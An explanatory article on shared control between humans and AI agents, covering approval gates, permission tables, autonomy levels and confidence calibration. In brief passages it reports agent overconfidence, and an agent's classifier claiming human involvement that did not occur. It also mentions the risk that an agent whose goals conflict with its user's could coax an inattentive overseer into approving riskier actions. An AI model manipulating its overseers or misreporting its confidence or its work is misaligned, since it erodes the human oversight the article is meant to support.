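# Shared control between humans and AI agents in operational systems: explanation, uncertainty reporting and requests for guidance

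## What shared control means and where the idea came from

Shared control is an arrangement in which a human and a machine can both determine what a system does. Engineers first developed it for robots in space and under the sea, where people could not easily go and the computers of the time could not manage alone. Many AI agents now work this way. A driverless taxi drives itself but sends a question to staff in an office when its software cannot interpret a row of traffic cones. A program that looks after a computer network fixes most faults alone and alerts an engineer to the rest.

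An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions. For example, an agent might detect a failing server, restart it, check whether the errors have stopped and try something else if they have not. A chatbot that only explains how to restart a server is not an agent in this sense. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024), a survey with a military focus, distinguishes this kind of autonomy from traditional automation, which follows pre-programmed rules and handles situations outside those rules poorly. The survey also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which is sensible because a capable agent may spend most of its time running ordinary scripts.

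An operational system, such as a power grid, telephone network or vehicle fleet, runs continuously, and its faults cost money or hurt people. It doesn't pause while people decide what to do. If it takes ten minutes to reach an engineer, for example, calls keep arriving at a failing telephone exchange during that time. The human operator is the person who answers the agent's questions, approves its actions or takes over from it, and may never handle physical controls.

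### A robotaxi fleet and a network agent

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its cars can ask remote workers for guidance. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with oddly placed cones, where the car asks a remote worker which lane the cones close. The worker sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the footage. The worker may mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a certain lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The car keeps reading its sensors while it waits, because the road may clear. It also weighs the reply against those readings, and it may stop if stopping is safest.

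In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 workers on duty worldwide at any given time to advise its fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per worker, or somewhat fewer if part of the fleet is parked. The ratio is feasible because the workers respond to requests instead of watching any car continuously, and the car can reject their advice.

The division is slightly less clear than that title suggests. Waymo also has an event response team in the United States for crashes and other safety incidents, and The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that this team can move a stopped vehicle. Tesla goes further and lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The office questioned seven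 companies, and all seven refused to disclose how often remote workers step in. Waymo therefore gave no figure that outsiders could use to check its statement that its cars resolve the vast majority of such situations unaided.

The other example is invented and simpler to analyze. An AI agent is responsible for keeping a company's online service running. This network agent can read telemetry, the stream of measurements (error rates, delays, load) that the company's machines send about themselves. It can restart a service, reroute traffic, change a firewall rule about which connections may enter, or roll software back to an earlier version. One engineer is on call around the clock, but may be asleep or already busy with a different fault.

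Waymo has a pool of people whose only job is to answer its cars' requests for guidance, while the network agent has one person who also has other work. A car can also usually stop when it is uncertain, but if a network agent stops, the fault continues.

### What counts as sharing

In shared control, the human and the agent can each alter the outcome while the system runs. Shared control lies between full automation, where no human can change what the system does during operation, and tools that only advise, such as a navigation app that proposes a route but leaves the choosing and driving to the driver.

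A person who watches but decides nothing does not share control, however senior their job title. An engineer who is emailed after each rollback is only an observer, but shares control if the message comes before the rollback, with enough time and information to refuse it. Monitoring alone also tends to be ineffective. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, and for the same reasons no person can check its decisions in real time.

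Robotics researchers often define shared control more narrowly. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) found no agreed definition and proposed their own, in which humans and robots are "interacting congruently in a perception-action cycle" on a task that either could do alone under ideal circumstances. Their typical example is a driver and a computer both applying force to the same steering wheel. The definition excludes full automation, manual control, decision support and traded control, in which human and machine take turns.

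Abbink and colleagues exclude trading control because the human and the robot are then not interacting at the same time. The human leaves the loop and returns later. Returning is difficult, and they separately note that rapid changes in what the robot can handle complicate when and how to hand over. But most people work with AI agents by taking turns, and a definition that excluded this would miss the hard part of the subject, such as an engineer being woken at night to step in. The wider sense, covering both simultaneous and alternating control, is therefore more useful here. Abbink and colleagues grant that trading may be preferable where the human has time to return and respond, since it frees that person's attention for other work.

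### Control, context and responsibility

Saying that a human and an agent "share" a system doesn't specify whether they divide control (who chooses and acts), context (who knows what) or responsibility (who answers for the outcome). A designer can assign each of the three separately, and often does so without noticing.

Suppose that errors on the online service triple just after a software release. The network agent, which has measurements from every machine, estimates a 90% chance that a rollback will fix them. The engineer knows that the release also changed the format of the customer database, so the old version cannot read any record written since. The telemetry does not show this. The agent sends a one-line request to roll back, and the engineer, who woke up about a minute ago, types "yes". The rollback stops the errors but leaves every customer unable to access recent records.

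The agent chose the action and carried it out, and the engineer could have stopped it. The engineer knew the decisive piece of context, but nothing in the request brought it to mind. The next morning, the log showed a human approval, so the engineer had to answer for an action the agent had chosen and the engineer had approved based on a summary someone else wrote. There was "a human in the loop", but that doesn't explain the failure. A related case has already happened on public roads. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote worker, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which cites a federal investigation. Waymo, however, says the car is in control at all times.

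### Terms for doubt, permission and failure

The 90% in the rollback story is a confidence figure. Confidence is the agent's stated or measured probability that an action or answer is right. Calibration is the agreement between such figures and what happens. If the network agent attaches 80% to each of 200 restarts and 160 of them work, it is calibrated at that level. If only 120 work, the engineer who trusted the figure planned for 40 failures and got 80. (How to obtain a figure worth trusting is a separate problem, and a hard one.)

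A request for guidance is a question the agent puts to a human operator before it continues, like the robotaxi's question about the cones. The agent asks only when it is uncertain, so it will not ask when it is wrong but confident. An approval gate is a point at which the agent must have a human's consent to act, however confident it is. If the company puts a gate on firewall changes, the network agent waits for approval whether its confidence is 60% or 99%.

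The fallback state is the safe condition the system enters when the agent cannot continue and receives no help. For a driverless truck, this usually means being stopped at the side of the road. Interiano (2026), writing for the trucking company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, said that the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a remote specialist fails to respond for any reason. May Mobility, another driverless-vehicle company, describes something close to an approval gate in a letter published alongside Interiano's. Its vehicle proposes a move outside its pre-approved driving behaviour and a remote worker approves it, but the vehicle may still reject or delay the move if the road has changed.

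Unlike a car, which can pull onto the hard shoulder, a network has no reliably safe state to fall back to. The designers of a network agent have to choose its fallback state in advance, and for some faults every available choice does damage. They might have the agent freeze all changes and leave traffic on the last routes that worked, which is sensible unless those routes are the ones failing.

### From undersea robots to robots that ask

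*Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "shared control" to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. Engineers there built systems for space operations that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the intended task and adjusted the control actions to suit it. In supervisory control, an older idea, the human set goals and the machine pursued them, which suited remote robots with delayed signals.

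Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, introduced two lasting tools. They distinguished sharing control, with human and computer active at the same time, from trading it, and they proposed a ten-level scale of automation. At the lowest level, the human does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer suggests an action, acts if the human approves, or acts unless the human objects in time. At the highest level, it does the whole job and decides whether to tell anyone. Current schemes for grading autonomy descend from this scale, which grades control but barely covers context and responsibility. For example, the engineer in the rollback story is at the "acts if the human approves" level whether or not the request mentions the database.

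Five years later, Bainbridge raised a concern that had been missing. Her paper reports no experiment of her own and draws mostly on studies of process plants and flight decks. She argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. The operator then has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual, after long stretches with no practice. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. A person who does not know which tasks the computer is handling, and how, has the same trouble as a human team that has not settled who is responsible for what.

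*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) addresses when a machine should speak up, which the ladder and the ironies do not cover. It treats this as a decision with benefits and drawbacks. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software may start the next step. Horvitz's test case at Microsoft was LookOut, a program that read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages. LookOut used that probability and the expected benefits and drawbacks of acting to decide whether to do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment. When it could not identify a day, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. A wrong guess annoyed the user for a few seconds. The same reasoning applies to systems where a wrong guess does far more harm, but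 the numbers used in it have to be estimated again for those systems.

Around the same time, Fong, Thorpe and Baur's *Collaborative Control* (1999) proposed reversing the usual relation between operator and robot by having the robot make requests of the human and treat that human as "an imprecise, limited source of information", much like any other noisy component. In their best-known demonstration, described in their *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction* (about 2001), the robot's sonar registered a cardboard cat as an obstacle and the robot stopped. It then sent the operator a camera image and asked whether it could drive through, a question of the same form as Waymo's about the cones. The operator said yes, and the robot drove on.

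The system built by Fong and colleagues already contained much of what later designs need. Each question had a priority and an expiry time, so that an operator in charge of several robots saw the most urgent question and never saw one that no longer mattered. Each question also had a rating for how accurate the person answering had to be. This was set to the maximum for a request to switch off the safeguards after a near-collision, and to zero for a request to come over and help with stalled motors. Fong and colleagues also required the robot to be able to keep itself safe without an answer, since the human might be away or mistaken.

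Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, asker of questions*, then watched eight volunteers drive the robot around a cluttered laboratory for about an hour each. The robot asked them questions as they drove, some of which the researchers triggered with false sensor readings. The study was observational, without measured scores, and eight people are too few to show how common a reaction is, but the reactions are still informative. Some volunteers stopped what they were doing whenever a question appeared, while others left questions unanswered for long periods. One compared the repeated queries to spam. Another, asked to choose the temperature at which the robot should stop for its own safety, set the limit "really high so I won't be bothered again".

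## Deciding which actions the agent may take alone

The volunteer who was annoyed by the robot's questions raised its temperature limit to stop them, and so changed what the robot could do alone. Designers can avoid this by setting the agent's permissions in advance, while nobody is tired or in a hurry.

The procedure starts with a list of everything the agent can do, in units that software can allow or refuse. "Fix the fault" is too broad for the list, whereas "restart a service" is about right. The designer then rates each action on four points: how much harm it does if it is wrong, whether anyone can undo it, how long the system can wait before the delay itself does damage, and who holds the knowledge needed to choose well. The ratings lead to one of four assignments:

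- **Act:** the agent goes ahead and records the action in a log.
- **Act and report:** the agent goes ahead and tells the human operator at once, so that someone can reverse the action.
- **Ask first:** the agent waits at an approval gate.
- **Human only:** the agent may collect information and make a proposal, but it has no means of carrying out the action.

A legal duty of oversight may determine whether the agent can take an action alone before anyone rates that action. An agent with permission to act can still ask for guidance when it is unsure, but whether a particular question is worth asking is a separate calculation.

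The network agent has five actions, including reading telemetry. The ratings below are invented but plausible for a medium-sized online service.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can someone undo it? | Time available | Who holds the knowledge | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry | Almost none | Nothing to undo | Any | Agent | Act |
| Restart a service | A minute of errors | It passes by itself | Minutes | Agent | Act |
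| Reroute traffic | Overload on the new route | Yes, in about a minute | A minute or two | Mostly the agent | Act and report |
| Change a firewall rule | Customers locked out or an attacker let in | The rule, yes; a break-in, no | Usually hours | Engineer, who knows which connections customers need | Ask first |
| Roll back software | Errors continue, or records become unreadable | Usually, but not if stored data has changed | 10 to 30 minutes | Agent knows the error rates, engineer knows what the release changed | Ask first; human only if the release changed stored data |

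The rollback row shows why knowledge needs its own column. The row has a gate because the agent cannot see what the release did to the database. A designer who considered only harm and reversibility might let the agent do rollbacks alone, since the engineer can easily undo most of them by reinstalling the new version. The row also has two assignments because splitting an action is often easier than arguing about a borderline case.

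A firewall change during an attack is harder to classify, because the possible harm is high and there is no time to wake anyone to approve it. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, accepts that an AI system may have to act on its own when time is too short, and gives cybersecurity as its example. It adds that the people overseeing such a system then need an especially clear view of what it is doing. A designer can often make this decision easier by giving the agent a smaller action. For instance, the agent might block one address with a rule that expires after 15 minutes and report the block, while permanent rules still require human approval.

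Suppose the agent makes 300 restarts, 40 reroutes, 12 firewall changes and 8 rollbacks in one month. If every change needed approval, the engineer would receive 360 requests, or 12 a day. If only firewall changes and rollbacks needed approval, as in the table, the engineer would receive 20, or about five a week. The difference matters because people stop reading requests that arrive too often, a problem the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls confirmation fatigue. Some companies now address it by screening actions automatically.

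### Stages of a task and roles of a person

"Ask first" applies to only one step of a longer job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the job into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) so that a designer can set the amount of automation separately for each. In a rollback, the network agent can gather all the measurements and do most of the analysis, with the engineer adding what the telemetry leaves out. The engineer then decides whether to roll back, and the agent carries out the rollback, because typing the commands by hand in the middle of the night only adds a risk of mistakes.

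The stage at which AI is used also affects the people working with it. In the experiments that the National Academies reviewed, automation improved results while it worked, but people came to depend on it and often did worse when it failed. The committee judged that AI that helps people understand events carries the least risk of this. AI that completes a whole function, from collecting data to acting, leaves people least aware of what is happening and most vulnerable when it is wrong. This is a reason not to assign "act" to a long chain of steps merely because each step looks harmless. For example, repeated small restarts can hide a failing disk from the engineer who will have to replace it.

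Some evidence from practitioners also favours setting the level of automation separately for each stage of a decision. *Designing by Degree* describes three ways of dividing the work on an uncrewed naval vessel. Two used the same level throughout, and the third varied it by stage. The experts who evaluated them judged that the third best matched operational, regulatory and technical conditions, but the evaluation did not measure how crews performed with the designs.

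Another way to describe the division is by what the person does. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defined five roles for an agent's user, in order of increasing autonomy for the agent:

- An **operator** plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand.
- A **collaborator** plans and works alongside the agent and can take over its tasks.
- A **consultant** gives preferences and expert advice while the agent leads.
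- An **approver** hears from the agent only when it is blocked or needs consent for something consequential.
- An **observer** can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

(Their "operator" is narrower than the human operator of the earlier definitions, who may fill any of the first four roles.)

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak agent can safely have a lot of autonomy on a simple, well-defined task. This usefully corrects the habit of widening an agent's permissions whenever a better model comes out. Capability still affects the first rating in the table, because a better agent is wrong less often. But it doesn't make a lost database recoverable or give the agent information that only the engineer has.

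The roles fit individual actions better than whole agents. The same engineer might approve an agent's firewall changes while doing little more than observing its restarts. Feng and colleagues also point out that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may not reliably recognise which ones are consequential. If the designer lists in advance the actions that need approval, the agent does not have to make that judgment in the cases the designer foresaw.

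The European aviation regulator, EASA, uses a different classification, which Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* sets out. It has three levels, each with two parts. Level 1 assists people, Level 2 covers human-AI teaming, and Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the AI decides and acts, with a human able to override it (3A) or without one (3B). Within Level 2, the system either cooperates, helping the user reach the user's own goal (2A), or collaborates, working jointly with the user toward a shared goal (2B). A system that suggests a diversion airport to a pilot who has asked for one is cooperating. If it and the pilot work out the diversion together, each revising the plan as the other adds facts, they are collaborating, and the designer has to provide for much more communication.

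EASA proposed its first specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, covering Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal, due in 2026, was to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). In September 2026 the agency was still moving toward those area-specific requirements (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

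### The objection that levels ignore dependence

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argued in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that levels of autonomy are the wrong starting point, because they describe how independent the machine is, while a designer of joint work mostly needs to know how the human and the machine depend on each other. They mainly criticized Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, especially the shortened version that later authors copied.

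They also argue that a machine that only lists options can hold much of the power, even though listing options looks like a lower level of autonomy than choosing an action. This happens when the machine filters the list and the person has no other way of learning what was possible. Suppose the network agent offers the engineer three earlier versions to roll back to but leaves out the best option, which is to switch off the one faulty feature. The engineer still makes the decision, but only among worse options.

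Another argument is that autonomy depends on the size of the task. A car that can follow a road but cannot handle traffic is semi-autonomous if the task is driving, and fully autonomous if the task is following an empty road. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough, so rating a whole agent at a single level gives very little information. The action table partly avoids this problem because it rates one action at a time, but the criticism about filtered options still applies to it.

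Johnson and colleagues proposed coactive design, which starts from the mutual dependence between human and computer. For each step, the designer writes down what the human and the computer each do and what they need from each other. When a person approves an action, for example, they need the computer to provide the proposed action, the reasoning behind it and a confidence level, while the computer needs their approval and any constraints on what it may do.

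Applying this to the rollback catches the failure that an approval gate missed. Under "constraints", the designer has to consider what an engineer might know that would limit a rollback, and will soon think of the format of stored data. The agent can then ask whether the release changed how the service stores records, which an engineer who has just woken up can answer. A "Roll back? yes/no" prompt would have satisfied the action table just as well, but it would not have prevented the damage.

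Johnson and colleagues also distinguish hard dependence, without which the task cannot proceed, from soft dependence, such as a warning or a message that one is running late. They suggest that handling soft dependence well separates great teams from good ones, but give no measurements to support this. For the network agent, it would include telling the engineer that a restart is taking twice as long as usual.

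Kaber and Endsley, two researchers who helped develop levels, offer a reasonable defense of them. They argue, according to the National Academies, that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let experimenters connect the amount of automation with its effects on people. They add that levels can change during operation and that every designer has to choose one anyway. The last point is very hard to dispute. When the agent tries to change a firewall rule, the software must either allow the change or block it, and an analysis of mutual dependence doesn't by itself determine which.

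Their claim about experiments is more open to question. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a response to Kaber, doubted that laboratory data of this kind can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in ways that nobody can deduce from simple ones. If they are right, a designer can use levels to write down permissions but should not expect published results to show which permissions will work in a particular control room.

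The two approaches also suit different stages of a project. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) recommended levels for early concept work, when the designer is looking for workable divisions of labour, and coactive design for detailed design and prototype tests. For the network agent, that would mean filling in the action table first and then listing the dependences for every "ask first" row. Listing them for restarts is probably not worth the time.

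### When the division should change

A division of work between humans and the agent that succeeds in routine operation may fail during a major incident. Designers can keep the division fixed, which makes it easy to learn and audit, or let it change during operation. The National Academies distinguish adaptive automation, in which the system changes the division, from adaptable automation, in which the human does.

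Adaptive automation can act when the person can't. US Air Force fighter aircraft carry a system that takes over the controls when it detects an imminent collision with the ground. The Academies credit it with saving several lives but note that it may encourage complacency. Adaptable automation lets people see a change coming and prepare for it. A 2021 review by Calhoun, which the Academies cite, found that it generally led to better performance and lower workload and that people preferred it, but the review had few studies to draw on. An operator in an emergency may also be too busy to change the settings of adaptable automation.

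Researchers have tried several triggers for a change: a timetable, a critical event, a drop in the operator's performance, physiological measurements and models of the operator's state. A timetable can help people retain their skills by giving them periods of manual work. Physiological measurements such as heart rate are of little use when the engineer is asleep at home. For the network agent, four other triggers seem practical.

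The simplest case is when the engineer does not respond. If errors are rising and the engineer has not answered for ten minutes, the agent may gain one extra permission that the company agreed beforehand, such as moving customers to a standby site. The company should name the permission exactly, because wording such as "whatever is necessary" would remove the table's limits while no engineer is responding.

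The agent should also ask before doing things it normally does alone when conditions are unusual. During a big sale, or while engineers are already repairing something else, a restart can do more harm than its rating indicates.

A change to the agent itself, such as a new model or tool, should also send the affected actions back to "ask first". Feng and colleagues propose a formal version, in which an outside body certifies the maximum autonomy an agent may have. The developer has to renew the certificate when the agent's specifications or surroundings change.

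The last trigger is the agent's record. Suppose the engineer has approved 50 rollbacks in a row and all of them went well. At the usual 95% confidence, that record is still compatible with a failure rate of about one in 17, because an agent that fails 5.8% of the time has a 5% chance of 50 successes in a row (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05). After 300 clean rollbacks, the highest compatible failure rate falls to about 1%. (A good approximation is three divided by the number of clean trials.) Fifty successes might be enough to remove the gate for restarts, where a failure causes a minute of errors, but they are far from enough where a failure would destroy the customer database. The calculation also assumes that future releases resemble past ones, and some of the successes may be due to the engineer, who could have refused bad proposals.

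The agent should be able to move an action toward "ask first" at any time, but only a person should be able to move one in the opposite direction. Mistakenly tightening a limit causes a delay, while mistakenly loosening one can cause irreversible harm. The silence rule is consistent with this because a person wrote it in advance. Feng and colleagues also warn that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

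### How people divide control in practice

Companies rarely publish how their staff use such permissions, but the data on programmers is unusually good. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and about a million actions by agents that customers built on its models. By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval for each action, but the user can switch this off.

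Experienced users ran the agent with full automatic approval more often, in over 40% of sessions by 750 sessions, compared with about 20% among people with fewer than 50. But they also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between starting and stopping.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in supervision, from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. The numbers are consistent with that interpretation, but also with others. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and new users may approve each action only because that is the default setting, as the company acknowledges. The interruption rate also does not measure whether people stopped the agent at the right moments. With customers' agents, some human involvement was visible for 87% of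 actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, which are harder to follow.

The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, it stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), then to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%) and get missing credentials or access (12%). Most stops were therefore to get a preference, information or access from the person, and only 11% were to get approval for an action.

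People's reasons for interrupting support this. The largest group, 32%, interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which the engineer in the rollback story failed to do. Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Asking more often on harder tasks is a good sign, but a weak one, because Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude also classified the human involvement, and manual checks found that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% figures for human involvement are upper limits.

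Only 0.8% of actions by customers' agents appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, requiring approval for every irreversible action would produce one request per 125 actions, which most people could handle. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require approval of every action, because this adds friction without necessarily adding safety. The company sells the agent and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the small share of irreversible actions supports it. It would be a mistake to apply the 0.8% figure to a power grid, because nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test work before release and often undo it.

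### Whether agents let better-placed people lead

Permission to act alone can also make an agent perform worse if it stops handing control to a person who is in a better position. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, tested this by having a language model and a human each control a figure in the same small maze. The team wins when either figure reaches the target. Only one figure can move per turn, and the model decides which. It may move its own figure or give the move to the human, with or without a recommended direction. The model sees the whole maze, but the human sees only the cells nearby.

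The starting positions determine who has the advantage. In some games the model's figure is five steps from the target and the human's is seven, in others the distances are reversed, and in the rest both figures are five steps away. The model has to infer who has the advantage from the map, since its instructions don't include the distances.

Li and colleagues first ran each model alone on 50 mazes. GPT 5.6 Sol and Command A+ finished all of them and Qwen 3.8 27B finished 98%, but Command R, an older model, finished only 22%. Four authors then played 120 games each, 480 in total. The researchers looked mainly at the first turn, when no earlier moves could have affected the positions.

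| Model | Gave the human the first move when the model was closer | When the distances were equal | When the human was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three strong models mostly gave the move to whoever was closer, while Command R's decisions to involve the human had little to do with position. Averaged over the three conditions, GPT 5.6 Sol gave the human 27.5% of first moves and Command R gave 42.5%, so measuring only how often an agent involves a person would have made the weakest model look the most collaborative. A company would make the same mistake if it counted its network agent's requests for guidance and treated a high number as a sign of caution.

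Even the strong models took the first move themselves in about a fifth of the games in which the human was closer. This did little harm here, because a seven-step route still fits within the ten-turn limit, and GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B finished every game.

The models almost never let people choose a direction without advice. Whenever a model gave the human a move on the first turn, it also recommended a direction, and exceptions were rare later on. This was sensible in the maze because the model could see the whole map. The human never had information that the model lacked, and the human's only possible advantage was being closer to the target. A network agent faces a harder case when the engineer knows something decisive and the agent should leave the choice to them. The maze did not include such a case, and four players who also designed the study are too few to show how other people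 would respond to the recommendations.

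## Obtaining and reporting a reliable confidence figure

The network agent needs a measure of how likely its choice is to be right so that it can hand the decision to the engineer at the right moment. In the rollback story, it gave only "90%". The engineer could not tell whether that figure came from a long record of rollbacks or was just a number the model generated, or what the other 10% consisted of.

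### Where the doubt comes from

An agent may be unsure because it lacks a fact, the goal is unclear, the task is beyond its skill, or the environment keeps changing. A person can resolve some of these causes far more easily than others.

| Source of doubt | Example for the network agent | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear goal | "Make the checkout page faster", with no word on whether higher costs are acceptable | A short answer from whoever set the goal |
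| Missing fact | Whether a release changed the format of stored data | A search if someone wrote it down, otherwise a person who knows |
| Limit of skill | A type of database fault that the agent has usually failed to fix | A person taking over the step; an answer alone may not help |
| Changing environment | Error rates that are several minutes old | A fresh reading, or waiting; a person often knows no more |

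In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 120 papers, mostly about agents built on large language models (LLMs). They suggest asking a clarifying question when an instruction is ambiguous, searching or handing over the task when knowledge is missing, and repeating the query when a tool is unreliable. They warn that asking people for facts they may not know uses up the time available for questions without reducing the uncertainty. Other sources of uncertainty they list include mistakes carried forward from earlier steps and false agreement among agents that share an error.

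Lin and colleagues do not list limits of skill separately, but *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from gaps in knowledge and ambiguous requests. The distinction is useful to an operator, who can type in a missing fact but has to take over the task if the agent lacks the skill.

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, write the total uncertainty of a run as a sum over its turns:

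U(run) = U(request) + Σ [U(action) + U(observation)]

An observation is what a tool or a person returns, and each term counts only the uncertainty that remains given what came before. Most existing methods estimate only the action term, so they can give a high confidence figure even when the request is vague or a reading is out of date.

No method of estimating confidence can account for a fact the agent has no reason to suspect. The 90% confidence figure for the rollback may have been well calibrated. If 90 of every 100 rollbacks given that figure work, the ones that make records unreadable are among the other ten, and only the engineer could have known that this was one of them.

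### What makes a figure reliable

Suppose the network agent reports 90% confidence in each of 200 actions, and 150 turn out right. Bad luck cannot plausibly explain the shortfall from the expected 180, because an agent with a true success rate of 90% would rarely get fewer than about 171 right.

Researchers mostly use three measures for this:

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** compares confidence with results. It sorts the actions into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share that were right in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here there is one group, and the error is |0.90 − 0.75| = 0.15.
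- **The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one. Here it is (150 × 0.1² + 50 × 0.9²) / 200 = 0.21. Lower is better, and an agent that always reports 50% gets 0.25.
- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right action has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Since every action here has the same figure, the AUROC is 0.5.

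The measures come apart when the agent reports the same 200 results differently:

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every action | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 75% for every action | 0 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 95% for 100 actions (95 right) and 55% for the other 100 (55 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.77 |

An agent that reports 75% for everything is perfectly calibrated, but the engineer still has no idea which 50 actions to check. With the split figures, checking only the 100 less certain actions would catch 45 of the 50 mistakes. An agent that has to choose when to ask needs this ability to rank its actions at least as much as it needs calibration. (Even a figure that has both does not settle whether to ask, which also depends on what a person could add and what the delay costs.)

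Lin and colleagues point out that ECE depends on the number and width of the groups, and that errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a group. Mixing actions causes a similar problem. In the month described earlier, 300 of the network agent's 360 changes were restarts and only 8 were rollbacks, so a single calibration error for the whole agent would mostly measure restarts. The company should compute the error separately for each type of action, even though the rollback figure will be very rough for a long time.

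### Four ways to obtain a figure

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to add a line to the agent's instructions that requires a probability with every proposed action. This adds only one line of output per step and works with any model, including those a company can access only through a supplier's interface.

The answers tend to be too high, however. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, even though the agent had less information beforehand, but the differences were not always significant. Calibration was best when the researchers presented the assessment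 as a search for bugs. A designer can easily do something similar by asking the agent what is wrong with a proposed rollback before asking how likely it is to work.

Another method calculates confidence from the model's token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. If the agent writes a command to restart server 14, software can collect the probability of each token in the command, then multiply or average them. This needs no extra calls to the model, but Oh and colleagues note that many of the strongest models do not consistently provide these probabilities. The method also mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about what to do. For example, "restart server 14" and "reboot server 14" split the probability between them even though they are the same action.

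A system can combine these two methods by showing the model its finished work, asking whether it succeeded, and using the probability of the token "True" as the confidence figure. This requires one extra model call and access to the token probabilities.

Sampling does not require such access. The designer has the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness, and counts how often the answers agree. If four out of five diagnoses of a fault point to the latest release, the agreement is 80%. This does not mean the diagnosis has an 80% chance of being right, because a model can make the same mistake every time. It is also difficult to tell whether two actions agree. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries may return the same result, while the same call may return different results an hour later.

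The number of model calls is a bigger obstacle. Taking five samples at each of 40 steps requires 200 calls instead of 40. Repeating a whole run is often impossible outside a simulator, because the first rollback changes the system before the second one starts.

The remaining method trains a separate predictor on the agent's past successes and failures. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes one that uses data from a complete run, including the token probabilities and how they changed from step to step, to estimate the probability that the run succeeded. Preparing the training data is laborious because someone has to collect runs and determine how each one ended. The predictor may also become less reliable if the agent's model or tools change.

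A simpler version only corrects the agent's existing figures. If actions reported at 90% succeed 75% of the time, the software replaces 90% with 75%. Lin and colleagues tested such a correction on 300 runs in which an agent searched for answers to questions. When trained on 25 labelled runs, it improved calibration in about three quarters of trials, and with 200 it almost always did, but it did not improve ranking. In another of their experiments, the correction cut the calibration error of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.650 to less than 0.001, but it gave nearly every case the same figure, and the AUROC was 0.498, about chance level.

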